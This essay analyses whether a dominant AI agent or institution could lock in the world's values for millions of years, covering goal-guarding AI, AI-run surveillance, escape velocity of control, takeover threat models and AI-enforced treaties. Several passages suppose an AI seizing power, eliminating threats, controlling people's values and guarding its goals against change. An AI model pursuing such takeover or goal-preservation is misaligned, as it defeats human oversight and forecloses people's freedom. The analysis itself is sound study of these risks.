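An agent's fixed goal can also be to carry out whatever people decide. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), the best-known proposal of this kind, proposes that a superintelligence act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. He would have asked for box B if he had known, so handing him box A doesn't really help him.

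For humanity as a whole, the machine would act only where people's improved wishes agree. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer the world toward a particular outcome. Where humanity's course can't yet be predicted, it would keep the options open and wait for people to decide. It could also rewrite itself, hand over to something else or shut down, if people would want that on reflection.

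The world's values can change even though this machine's goal never does. If nobody can predict what people will conclude on reflection, the machine's rise to power locks in very little under the uncertainty test. Its rise does make it predictable that those conclusions, whatever they are, will govern the world.

Ord's test is harder to apply. If the machine follows what living people actually decide, little is locked in, because they can change nearly anything. But if it follows a prediction of what they would decide, a person who rejects the prediction may be unable to overrule it. Yudkowsky says we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's true wishes while Fred protests, but he argues that a superintelligence calls for different precautions, partly because humans are bad at predicting one another's wishes and too eager to interfere.

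The builders of such a machine could still have a large influence on the outcome. They have to define what counts as a person's improved wish before the machine can ask people for a better definition, and Yudkowsky notes that different starting definitions might settle into different final ones. Suppose the builders are equally likely to choose either of two definitions, and each leads to its own final result 99 percent of the time. The odds between the two results are even before the builders choose and 99 to 1 afterward. Their choice would then lock in the future, even though the machine only ever does what people would want.

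### Stability with some doors left open

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a more general way to combine stability with change. An institution's values could depend on certain people's decisions and be protected against every other influence. They think it plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. An institution able to prevent a revolution could still let the population change its policies by voting.

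A constitution with an amendment clause works similarly. Guards who protect it faithfully will stop a general from rewriting it, but they will enforce an amendment passed by the proper procedure. If an agent's final goal is to uphold such a constitution, then keeping its goal means protecting the amendment procedure and whatever text it produces. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill likewise says the values that might last include "values that contain a recipe for how they might reflect and change over time".

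A fixed goal can require an agent to give up power. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a machine somewhat more intelligent than humans, with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies while people worked out how to create much greater intelligence safely. Its programmed goals include a strong inhibition against changing those goals and an instruction to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. This machine is more likely to step down if it keeps its goals, because a machine whose goals drifted might decide to stay in power.

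Goertzel says he has no idea what would happen after the 200 years, and that this is the point of the plan. If he is right, the machine's rule is not global value lock-in, though its choice of successor might be. A later article on the same proposal, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also discusses a machine that would prevent the leap to far greater intelligence forever. The two machines could behave identically for two centuries, so an observer would have to know the full content of their goals to tell which one had locked in the future.

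Goertzel accepts that the machine might misinterpret its instructions, so he would also instruct it to listen to thoughtful people who think it has done so. But it might misinterpret that instruction too. If it did, and then faithfully protected its goals, it would also preserve the mistake.

An institution that leaves some options open may still rule them out later. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a group could first make society stable in other respects, then reflect for hundreds of years and gradually become surer of its values. The values might end up extremely stable without a clear moment when they became locked in.

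### Dictators who might change their minds

A human dictator could also leave the future open, by ceding power or by reflecting at length on what to do with it. MacAskill gives several reasons to think this unlikely. Moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views in open debate, which a dictator doesn't have to do. Someone who becomes a global dictator is also more likely than most people to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic.

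Technology could make reflection even less likely. If people learn to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely, a zealot could choose to become so certain of a religion that no evidence would ever change their mind. MacAskill points out that some preferences would be self-reinforcing, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher and to keep that wish.

If a dictator remains willing to reflect, the world's eventual values may be hard to predict, but they depend on one person's thinking instead of everyone's. If ten value systems were equally likely before the takeover and the dictator would seriously consider only three, the takeover has already ruled out seven. MacAskill therefore says that a global dictatorship would have lasting effects even if it didn't settle on one outcome.

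### The argument that other people's values are future threats

A defender of the scope premise can reply that even a modest agent has to worry about what other people might later want. The valley's neighbors may be content to leave it alone today, but their grandchildren may want to dam it. Bostrom concludes that an agent with a goal such as calculating pi would often have reason to eliminate potential threats "to itself and its goal system", if it could. So perhaps the valley's keeper should control everyone's values.

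The motive in this reply is real, but people endanger the valley only if they have both a reason to attack it and the means. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each century that some group wants to destroy the valley, and such a group has a 10 percent chance of acquiring the means. The risk is then 2 percent per century. If the keeper controls weapons so well that the chance of acquiring the means falls to 0.01 percent, the risk falls to 0.002 percent. Controlling everyone's desires as well could remove at most the remaining 0.002 percentage points.

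But over a million years, a risk of 0.002 percent per century adds up to about 18 percent, so a patient agent still has a substantial reason to do more. It could make its control of weapons a hundred times more reliable, which would cut the total to about 0.2 percent, or it could start controlling what people want. The threat argument supports fixing other people's values only if doing so is easier or safer than improving the control of weapons.

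Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider how much control a dominant institution would need, though they call their answer speculative. If loyal AI systems did all its essential work, other people could harm it only by attacking it, not by refusing to cooperate. The institution would therefore need to stop others from acquiring great military power and from escaping beyond its reach, where they could build a rival civilization. It would probably not need to control ideas. Human rulers censor ideas because they depend on soldiers and officials who might be persuaded to change sides, but this institution would depend on loyal machines.

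There are two partial exceptions. If certain arguments could corrupt the institution's own AI systems, it might have to keep those arguments from spreading. And if it relied on a kind of AI that was very stable but not the most capable, it might have to stop others from developing more capable AI. Finnveden and his co-authors are also unsure about hacking, because a centralized world might be vulnerable to attacks that would do less harm to a decentralized one.

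How intrusive this policing is depends partly on who does it. In another future on Tegmark's list, as Conn summarizes it, humans permanently prevent superintelligence by banning some AI research, and they need an Orwellian surveillance state to do it. The Gatekeeper has the same aim but interferes as little as possible. An enforcer that can reliably detect a forbidden project has less reason to restrict everything that might lead to one.

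In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom suggests that a ruling superintelligence might even increase the diversity of its population if this helped it achieve its goals. A good world government might maintain many different societies so that a failing one could learn from the others.

### When limited policing still settles a great deal

An agent that only blocks rivals and dangerous weapons controls much less than one that fixes everyone's beliefs, but it can still close off much of the future. If it forbids everyone to leave Earth, people can freely change their religions and governments, but they can never govern the rest of the solar system by their own values. The same is true if the agent has already claimed all the space within reach, although it then wouldn't need to stop people from traveling. The agent restricts far less of the future if it lets settlers go and only sends inspectors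 with them to look for weapons.

Whether a permanently dominant agent automatically produces global value lock-in depends on what "powerful actors" means in the definition of lock-in. An agent that has disarmed all its rivals is the only actor that could win a war. If only military strength counts as power, then all powerful actors hold the agent's unchanging values, and global value lock-in follows. But this would make the scope premise true by definition, even for the keeper of one valley. If power also includes deciding how people live and what they do with most of the world's resources, the keeper leaves nearly all of that power to others.

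Fixing others' values might also become so easy that an agent does it for a very small gain in safety. MacAskill expects most beings created after AGI to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A ruler that filled the world with beings who would never rebel wouldn't need to watch them. *What is lock in* reports that Ord's *The precipice* includes a "desired dystopia" in its list of disasters, alongside dystopias that rulers enforce and ones that nobody wants.

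The valley's keeper would need to give each new being only one fixed preference, a strong dislike of harming the valley. It could leave their religion, politics and tastes to them. An agent that wanted complete safety might go further, since almost any belief could in principle lead someone to harm the valley, but each additional restriction would add less safety than the one before. MacAskill warns that a world that at first commits only to minimal moral norms might end up with much more extensive lock-in. An agent has little reason to stop adding restrictions if it loses nothing by them, but it has a reason to stop early if it benefits from other people's inventions or places even a slight value on their freedom.

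### Whether everyone would end up with the same values anyway

The scope premise faces a different objection if moral reflection leads everyone to the same conclusions. The world's long-run values would then already be settled, whoever came to power, so an agent's rise could not lock them in. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that a surprising number of readers of early drafts held a strong version of this view. They thought even a global dictator would probably discover what is truly good, come to want it, and mostly achieve it.

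There is some evidence that moral views converge. People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many societies have abandoned slavery and accepted democracy, at least in name. Much moral disagreement also comes from disagreement about facts, which superintelligent advisers could help resolve.

The essay argues that this evidence is weak. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different ultimate goals can still agree on wanting them. Social pressure also produces agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a divine revelation against it after intense pressure from the United States government. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their values may move further apart as they do more. Similarly, two people who walk from the same spot in directions 10 degrees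 apart are less than 2 meters apart after 10 meters, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles.

The essay then covers the possibility that there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. Reflection might lead people to the same moral beliefs, but the correct morality might seem so strange that they wouldn't want to follow it. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people, they might prefer not to learn the truth; otherwise, they might learn it and ignore it.

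If there are no such facts, we have little reason to expect people with different starting points and different ideas about how to reflect to arrive at exactly the same values. Even two people who want to maximize pleasure would, to share the same values, have to agree on which of countless possible experiences are the most pleasant and what kinds of mind should have them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are somewhat more open to convergence. They say it doesn't seem impossible that all institutions willing to pursue philosophy far enough would end up behaving very similarly. If so, their claim that an institution could stabilize many different values would apply only to institutions that refused to investigate some questions.

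Convergence would make little difference to an agent that guards its goals against change. Bostrom argues that even if any fully rational being would understand and obey certain moral facts, a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever else full rationality requires. A paperclip maximizer might understand morality perfectly and still make paperclips. Suppose human reflection would certainly lead to one set of values if nothing interrupted it, but such a machine has a 50 percent chance of taking over first. Two outcomes are then possible, and the machine would settle which one occurs by taking over. Convergence removes the danger of lock-in only if whoever holds power lets reflection change their goals.

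## How long dominant control could last

The duration premise requires an agent's control to last for at least millions of years, so the risk of collapse must be extremely low. An agent that rules the world and dictates its values has not locked them in if its rule will probably collapse within a few centuries, because a well-informed observer can then say little more about the values of the distant future than before the agent took over.

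If the risk of control ending is *r* every year, the chance of it lasting a million years is (1 − *r*)<sup>1,000,000</sup>. For a 50 percent chance, *r* must be below about 7 in 10 million. For a 90 percent chance, it must be below about 1 in 10 million.

An article on the website Resilience mentions a study in which the average polity lasted 201 years. If the risk was constant, that average implies about a 0.5 percent chance of ending each year, which is some 7,000 times too high for an even chance of lasting a million years. A ruler who removed 99.9 percent of that risk would still have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting that long.

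In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill warns against simply projecting this record forward. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it eventually settles in a slot. The record's relevance depends on whether the causes of past collapses would still operate.

### What ended past regimes

Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib in 2005 whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, China moved toward a market economy after Mao died, and Nazi Germany lost a war. If such regimes always fail quickly, they pose little long-term danger, but if the world was just lucky, the next one might last.

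*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that a dominant institution run by AI systems could remove each of four causes of past instability.

*Foreign intervention* includes influence by example and by threat, as well as conquest. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no foreign neighbors to invade it, tempt its officials or frighten it into changing.

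*Aging and succession* bring in new leaders with new views. AI systems need not age, and stored copies would protect them from accidents and assassins. It is unclear how much this alone would prolong their rule. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg found that without aging the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, evidently because most lose power in other ways first, although Caplan gives succession more weight. If four independent causes contributed equally to a total yearly risk of 0.5 percent of losing power, removing three of them would extend the average reign only from 200 years to 800.

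*New technology* can favor new values or help them spread, as the printing press helped Protestantism. This effect would end once people or machines had invented everything important. Until then, a dominant institution would rely on its lead over everyone else.

A rebellion can succeed because soldiers and officials join it or stand aside, which loyal machines in every essential job would prevent. Otherwise the rebels must be strong enough to beat a loyal army, which the institution could prevent with a large enough advantage in strength. It could also assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, one watcher for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold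 per decade in the past. After a 100-fold fall, the surveillance would cost $7 trillion a year, which a much richer world could easily afford. Finnveden and his co-authors expect that much less surveillance would probably be enough.

### Natural disasters

Natural disasters could also end an institution's control. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. At that rate, the chance of avoiding both for a million years, or 10,000 centuries, is about 37 percent. An institution as vulnerable to natural disasters as present-day humanity would therefore have less than an even chance of lasting that long, even without human enemies.

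A machine civilization should be much sturdier than a human one. Biological diseases can't infect machines. Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions do most of their worldwide damage by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops, but machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled. If these advantages cut the risk to a tenth, the chance of lasting a million years would rise to about 90 percent.

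Over longer periods, the institution would have to leave Earth, because the changing Sun will kill all plants and animals there within one or two billion years. It could settle a few neighboring solar systems, close enough to exchange messages within years. It could also spread across many galaxies, but those colonies would be too far apart to communicate, so each would have to keep the original values by itself. They could all carry the same rules for settling any differences if they met again.

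### How sure the authors are, and what they assume

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about storing information and preventing outside disruption solid. They are less certain that designers could give AI systems the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting. They are especially confident that a civilization on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology to do so. They put at least a 20 percent probability on such stability being possible for trillions of years, and consider it more likely than not if aliens don't interfere.

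These figures concern what someone could build, and they depend on the generous assumptions that AI systems can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, that the institution can make as many reliably loyal systems as it likes, and that it tries to keep its power for as long as possible. The most important assumption is that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. The argument that it could suppress any rebellion relies heavily on this assumption, so that argument doesn't support the power premise.

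### Lock-in escape velocity

A short period of control can grow into an indefinite one, so a new ruler would not need a million-year plan. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*.

Whether dominant control lasts depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls from one stage to the next. Suppose the first stage lasts 10 years and carries a 10 percent chance of losing power, and each later stage is twice as long as the one before. Seventeen stages then cover about 1.3 million years.

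| Risk in each stage | Chance of lasting 17 stages | Chance of lasting indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 81% | 81% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 70% | None |
| 10% every time | 17% | None |

In the first row the risk halves at each stage, so the risks add up to only 20 percentage points, and the chance of surviving every stage is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81 percent. In the second row the risks shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit, and the ruler eventually falls. A constant 10 percent risk per stage also makes an eventual fall certain, but it leaves a 17 percent chance of lasting more than a million years, because each stage is twice as long as the last. If every stage were 10 years long, the chance of lasting a million years would be practically zero.

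There are reasons to expect the risk of collapse to fall over time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution could spread its spending on stability over many years and learn from experience. Rulers might also need strong protection just to stay in power for their own lifetimes. If AI sped up social change a hundredfold, fifty years in office would bring as much upheaval as 5,000 years used to, and a government as prone to collapse as past ones would almost certainly fall. Once rulers had built the surveillance and enforcement to get through those fifty years, keeping those systems working much longer might require little more.

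MacAskill concludes that the point of no return could come long before anyone has the means to hold power permanently, and thinks it likely that someone could already reach escape velocity today. Values can also outlast the people who secured them. The American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have lasted, in modified form, for about 250 years. If the United States led the way to superintelligence and AI systems then enforced institutions based on those values, the founders would have influenced the very distant future. This example shows how influence might carry over through a long series of periods, but 250 years covers only a few of them.

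The 81 percent figure also requires a steeper fall in yearly risk than it seems to. Because each stage is twice as long as the last and half as risky, the yearly risk must fall to a quarter each time, from about 1 percent in the first stage to about 2 in a trillion by the seventeenth. No ruler can achieve this if planning can't reduce some dangers. If an unavoidable danger adds a risk of 1 in a million per year, the chance of lasting a million years can't exceed 37 percent, and the chance of lasting ten million is less than 1 in 10,000.

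### Aliens and unknown physics

Aliens might eventually threaten a dominant power's control. In his review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that even a power that dominated Earth's civilization for a very long time would face alien competitors "in roughly a billion years". He concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here."

The estimate comes from a model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). Advanced life seems to need several very unlikely steps, so most of it should appear on long-lived planets far in the future. Humans therefore look surprisingly early. The model explains this with "loud" civilizations that expand quickly, visibly change the space they control and prevent new civilizations from arising there. Since they will eventually fill the universe, only civilizations that arise early can find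 the space around them unoccupied. Hanson and his co-authors estimate that loud civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that we could meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

This result depends on a disputed question about what people can infer from their own existence. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* compares two rules for doing so. The first rule favors theories on which more observers like us could exist, and implies that many expanding civilizations will almost certainly appear in the part of the universe we could affect. The second favors theories on which we are typical among the observers who do exist, and gives about 85 percent confidence that no such civilizations will appear there. The second conclusion reverses if it is certain that planets around stars that outlive the Sun can support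 advanced life.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) adds that alien machines might expand without changing the sky in ways we would notice. If so, we can't rule out nearby competitors just because we see none.

Hanson's objection is a good argument against control that lasts forever, but it does little to weaken the duration premise, which requires only millions of years. Even his earliest estimate for meeting aliens, 200 million years, is much longer than that. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman already treat aliens as the most likely thing to end an otherwise stable future. They add that meeting aliens might change nothing in territory already held, if defending it were much easier than attacking it.

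Unknown physical events also matter mostly over very long periods. People have studied the universe scientifically for a few hundred years, but it has existed for over 13 billion. A forecast for the next million years adds little to that age, while one for the next trillion covers a period more than 70 times as long. The lack of a universal catastrophe so far is imperfect evidence of safety even for the shorter period, because nobody would be here to record an event that destroyed everything.

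### Decay and unforeseen failures

A more immediate objection is that large systems tend to decay from within. In *Will World Government Rot?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes how this happens to software. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, separate parts come to depend on one another. Further changes become harder, until someone replaces the program with a new one. Hanson sees similar decay in legal codes, firms and empires, and worries that a world government would be a single point of failure for the whole planet.

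Some historical evidence supports this. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) analyzed states with the statistical methods used to study death in living things. They found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then leveled off. Possible causes include environmental damage, growing complexity and inequality. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) reports that the data covered 324 premodern states over five millennia. In it, the archaeologist Tim Kohler, one of the researchers, says that outside shocks are often just triggers, and that whether they bring down a society depends on its internal dynamics. If he is right, removing foreign enemies may remove a trigger for collapse without fixing the internal weaknesses behind it.

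However, none of these states ruled the world or ran on loyal machines. An AI-run institution could keep clean copies of its software and laws and return to them when later versions became unmanageable. Without rivals, it might also decay for a very long time before anything replaced it. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that world governments of existing kinds probably wouldn't last long. But he fears that a much more competent kind could effectively prevent rivals from rising if its goal was to preserve itself. Such a government would use a system he calls futarchy, which ties policy to measurable goals.

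Even a competent institution would find it hard to know that it was safe. If a system has run for *n* years without failing, a standard statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence only that its yearly risk is below about 3/*n*. After three centuries without a collapse, that limit would be 1 percent. To establish a yearly risk below 7 in 10 million from experience alone, the institution would need over four million trouble-free years. It could run simulations instead, but these would test only for the failures their designers had thought to include. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about outside attacks, and a long quiet period might hide a flaw in software that every copy shares.

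### From feasible to likely

The ability to make a regime last for a million years doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky notes that most governments today don't aim to keep things as they are, because they answer to people whose lives they are trying to improve. He adds that this may change if technology eventually leaves little to improve.

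Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman connect the two questions by arguing that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1 percent per year, the chance is over 99 percent after 5,000 years. But the yearly chance may fall. If it starts at 0.1 percent and halves every century, the chance of ever entering such a state is only about 18 percent. They reply that a society that had made every such state permanently unlikely would already have stabilized something important about itself. This is true, but the stable feature could be a safeguard against dictators, which is very different from a lasting dictatorship.

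MacAskill thinks lasting effects are reasonably likely to begin within our lifetimes. Rulers have often tried to wipe out competing beliefs, as Pope Innocent III did when his crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars. People who expected to live indefinitely would also have selfish reasons to keep their power. MacAskill estimates that uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

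The escape-velocity scenario assumes that the rulers' motives stay constant and they keep wanting more time, as a reader noted in a comment on MacAskill's 2025 post about the idea. If there is a 5 percent chance at the end of each stage that the rulers decide to step down or open the system up, the chance that they never do so in seventeen stages is 42 percent. Combined with the 81 percent chance of surviving every other danger, this leaves about a 34 percent chance of unbroken control.

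MacAskill also describes a benign version in Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*. The leading country might pause AI development for a month to think, then use what it learned to decide whether to extend the pause. In this version the motives are supposed to change, because each period is meant to let people reconsider.

Changing motives are much more likely to prevent lock-in by human rulers than by the agent in the original argument. That agent protects its goals so that it will still have them at the next stage. If its defenses against internal drift work, and its goal does not require it to hand over power, the 5 percent chance of a change of heart largely disappears.

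## Agreements among several agents that fix the future without a single ruler

Several powers can meet Forethought's definition of global value lock-in as well as a single ruler can. If ten AI agents are each too weak to overcome the other nine, the power premise is false, but they might still agree on how to divide the world and find a way to make the division last.

### Why rivals might settle

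Suppose that A and B both want the same 100 units of resources. A would win a war with 60 percent probability, and the war would destroy 20 units. The winner would take the remaining 80, so A can expect 48 from fighting and B can expect 32. If they settle instead, they can also share the 20 units that the war would have destroyed. Adding half of those to what each could expect from fighting gives A 58 and B 42, so both do better than they would by fighting. The same is true of any division that gives A between 48 and 68.

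Here each unit is worth as much as the last, so the only reason to settle is to save the 20 units. Caution can be a much stronger reason to settle. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China control 10 units each and have even chances of dominating the world. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser 1. If each country cares about proportional gains, so that going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000, the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would guarantee each country 5,000. Even a country with a 90 percent chance of winning would value the gamble at only about 4,000 and should accept half. With a 95 percent chance, it would hold out for more than 6,300.

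A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible has no such reason for caution. It values 10,000 units twice as much as 5,000, so the even gamble is worth 5,000.5 units to it, slightly more than the even split. It would settle only if fighting used up or destroyed something.

Rivals that want different things can gain even more. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine a majority that wants a pleasant, familiar kind of society and a minority that wants as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy within reach, both get nearly everything they want. Sometimes the same resources can serve two goals. People who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could build one society whose members are both blissful and wise.

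The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes one group that wants to end the suffering of wild animals and another that wants to preserve nature's diversity. They might agree to remove only some of the suffering animals, starting with those the second group cares about least. If each group considers this 60 percent as good as complete victory, both should prefer it to a 50 percent chance of complete victory.

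Differences in goals don't always help agents reach an agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two people who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods, so no activity would satisfy both. Two AI agents whose goals each required all matter to be arranged in a different, very particular way would be in the same position.

### Why such bargains fail among humans

If war always wastes something, two rational governments should be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks what stops them. He argues that the lack of a world government to punish aggressors does not explain this, since war is wasteful even when nobody punishes it. He sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who leave the suffering to others, and finds two good explanations.

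One is hidden information. Governments know things about their own weapons and resolve that their rivals don't, and they can often get a better deal by misrepresenting them. Suppose B has a secret weapon and thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, while A still thinks its own chance is 60 percent. B now expects 56 from a war and A expects 48. Together they expect 104, but there are only 100 units to divide, so no deal can satisfy both. B could tell A about the weapon, but a weaker B would make the same claim, and proving it might show A how to defeat the weapon. Fearon gives the example of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, citing a historian who thinks many Russians underrated the Japanese army partly because it deliberately concealed its strength.

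The other explanation is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because at least one side would later have reason to break it. Suppose A's 58 units would make it stronger and raise its chance of winning a later war to 75 percent. A would then expect 60 from fighting and B would expect 20, so a new deal reached in the same way would give A 70 and B 30. A could promise never to ask for more than 58, but nothing would make it keep the promise. B can foresee this and expects 32 from fighting now, so it should fight, even though both sides would be better off if the original division lasted.

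Fearon concludes that this problem leads rational states to fight preventive wars, and that a rival's growth alone would not be enough to cause one. A LessWrong discussion, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies both explanations to AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly from commitment problems. The worry is reasonable because a lead in AI might shift the balance of power within months, leaving little time to work out guarantees.

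Fearon also considers prizes that the rivals cannot divide, such as a throne. He finds this explanation less convincing, since they could compensate the loser, take turns or draw lots.

### Treaties that AI systems enforce

AI might make both problems easier to solve. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, suggests that cryptography could one day let a government prove a fact about its forces without revealing anything else. Machines might also be able to show one another their goals, which human leaders cannot do. But an AI built like today's neural networks may not understand its own workings much better than we understand our brains. Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will favor openness over deception.

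Deposits could help agents keep their promises. In the example, once A had grown stronger, it would gain 2 units by attacking, because it would expect 60 from war and has 58 under the treaty. If it would lose a deposit of 5 units by attacking, it would do better to keep the peace. The deposit must be held where A could not seize it after winning.

Forethought's paper on early agreements describes several stronger arrangements. Both sides could grow in step, inspect each other and punish small violations before any violation could be decisive. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar when they limited missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Growing in step would fail if one side could secretly build whatever it needed to break away. Each side could also give an AI system control of its retaliation, so that the system would strike back even when retaliation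 no longer served any purpose. Or each side could install a system that would damage that side if it broke the treaty. In both cases the other side would have to check that the system worked that way.

The most ambitious arrangement is an armed force that both sides build together, strong enough to deter either of them and run by AI systems whose goal is to uphold the treaty. If humans commanded such a force, anyone who captured or corrupted it could rule the world. The paper suggests that AI commanders could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify because both sides would design them.

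The 2015 Underhanded C Contest gives some reason for doubt. It asked entrants to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked correct but was designed to give false results. As Assadi recounts, the winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Governments that built an army together would have far stronger reasons to hide such a flaw, and they could hide it in far more code.

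If the enforcement works, the treaty could last a very long time. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that two countries could preserve a treaty using the same stored copies and resets that a single dominant institution would use. They would also have to verify that every military and police AI in both countries obeyed the treaty. He thinks this would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AI's goals from its weights. He also thinks both sides might want such a treaty to avoid the waste of conflict.

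An enforcer that could defeat every signatory would itself dominate the world. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes binding agreements of this kind. Under the power premise, one agent wins this dominance for itself, but here the signatories would create it by consent. No one would rule in the ordinary sense, but the enforcer would uphold every clause, including badly drafted ones.

### Merging into one agent

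Rivals could also replace themselves with a single agent that pursues both their goals. This would solve the commitment problem, because neither rival would be left to break the promise. Like Bostrom's agent that adopts promise-keeping to win trust, each party would give up its old goal because it expected that doing so would serve that goal better.

The usual recipe comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. A plan is *Pareto optimal* if no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for the other. If the parties have the same beliefs, then every Pareto optimal plan maximizes the expected value of

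*w*<sub>A</sub>*U*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>*U*<sub>B</sub>,

where *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub> are the parties' utilities and *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub> are fixed weights. They then need to bargain only over the weights.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows that fixed weights fail when the parties' beliefs differ. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Splitting the cake gives each 20.

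A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. With equal weights, it scores an even split at 20 and a whole cake for either person at 15, so it always splits the cake. It would give Alice the whole cake only if her weight were at least two-thirds, but with that weight it would never give Bob the whole cake when the cake looked green.

Critch proves that a Pareto optimal machine must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what the machine has since observed. If the cake looks red, equal starting weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27 and splitting it scores 20, so Alice gets the cake. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) develops the result further.

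Small differences in forecasting skill can lead to large differences in influence. Suppose Alice gives a 60 percent probability to each of 20 events that then happen, and Bob gives each of them 50 percent. Alice's weight becomes 1.2<sup>20</sup>, or about 38, times Bob's. Both would have agreed to this beforehand because each expected to be the better forecaster. The merger permanently fixes the rule for sharing influence, but under that rule one party's values may later lose almost all their influence. An agent that cares about its goal above all should therefore be very sure of its beliefs before it merges on these terms.

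Critch also lists problems that the theorem leaves open. The theorem doesn't determine which weights to choose, since a machine that served only Alice would be Pareto optimal too. In the war example, A would refuse any merger that it valued at less than the 48 units it expects from fighting. Each party therefore has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do without a deal, and perhaps to misreport its beliefs and goals. Hidden information can then prevent a merger, as it can prevent an ordinary peace.

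### When no one can conquer anyone

A division of the world can also last without a treaty if attacking is much harder than defending. Suppose A holds 58 units and B holds 42, and A would use up 10 units trying to take B's share. If the attack had a 20 percent chance of success, A would expect to capture 8.4 units, less than it would use up, so it should not attack. At 30 percent, it would expect to capture 12.6 units and should attack. In a *defense-dominant* world, an attack is so unlikely to succeed, or uses up so much, that even a weak owner can keep what it has.

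Earlier periods in which defense was easier than attack ended, as when new weapons overcame castles and trenches. Assadi mentions hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans, whom farming societies couldn't displace until ships could reach them. To last indefinitely, the defensive advantage would have to survive every later invention. MacAskill argues that it might, if defense is still easier once people or machines have invented everything important.

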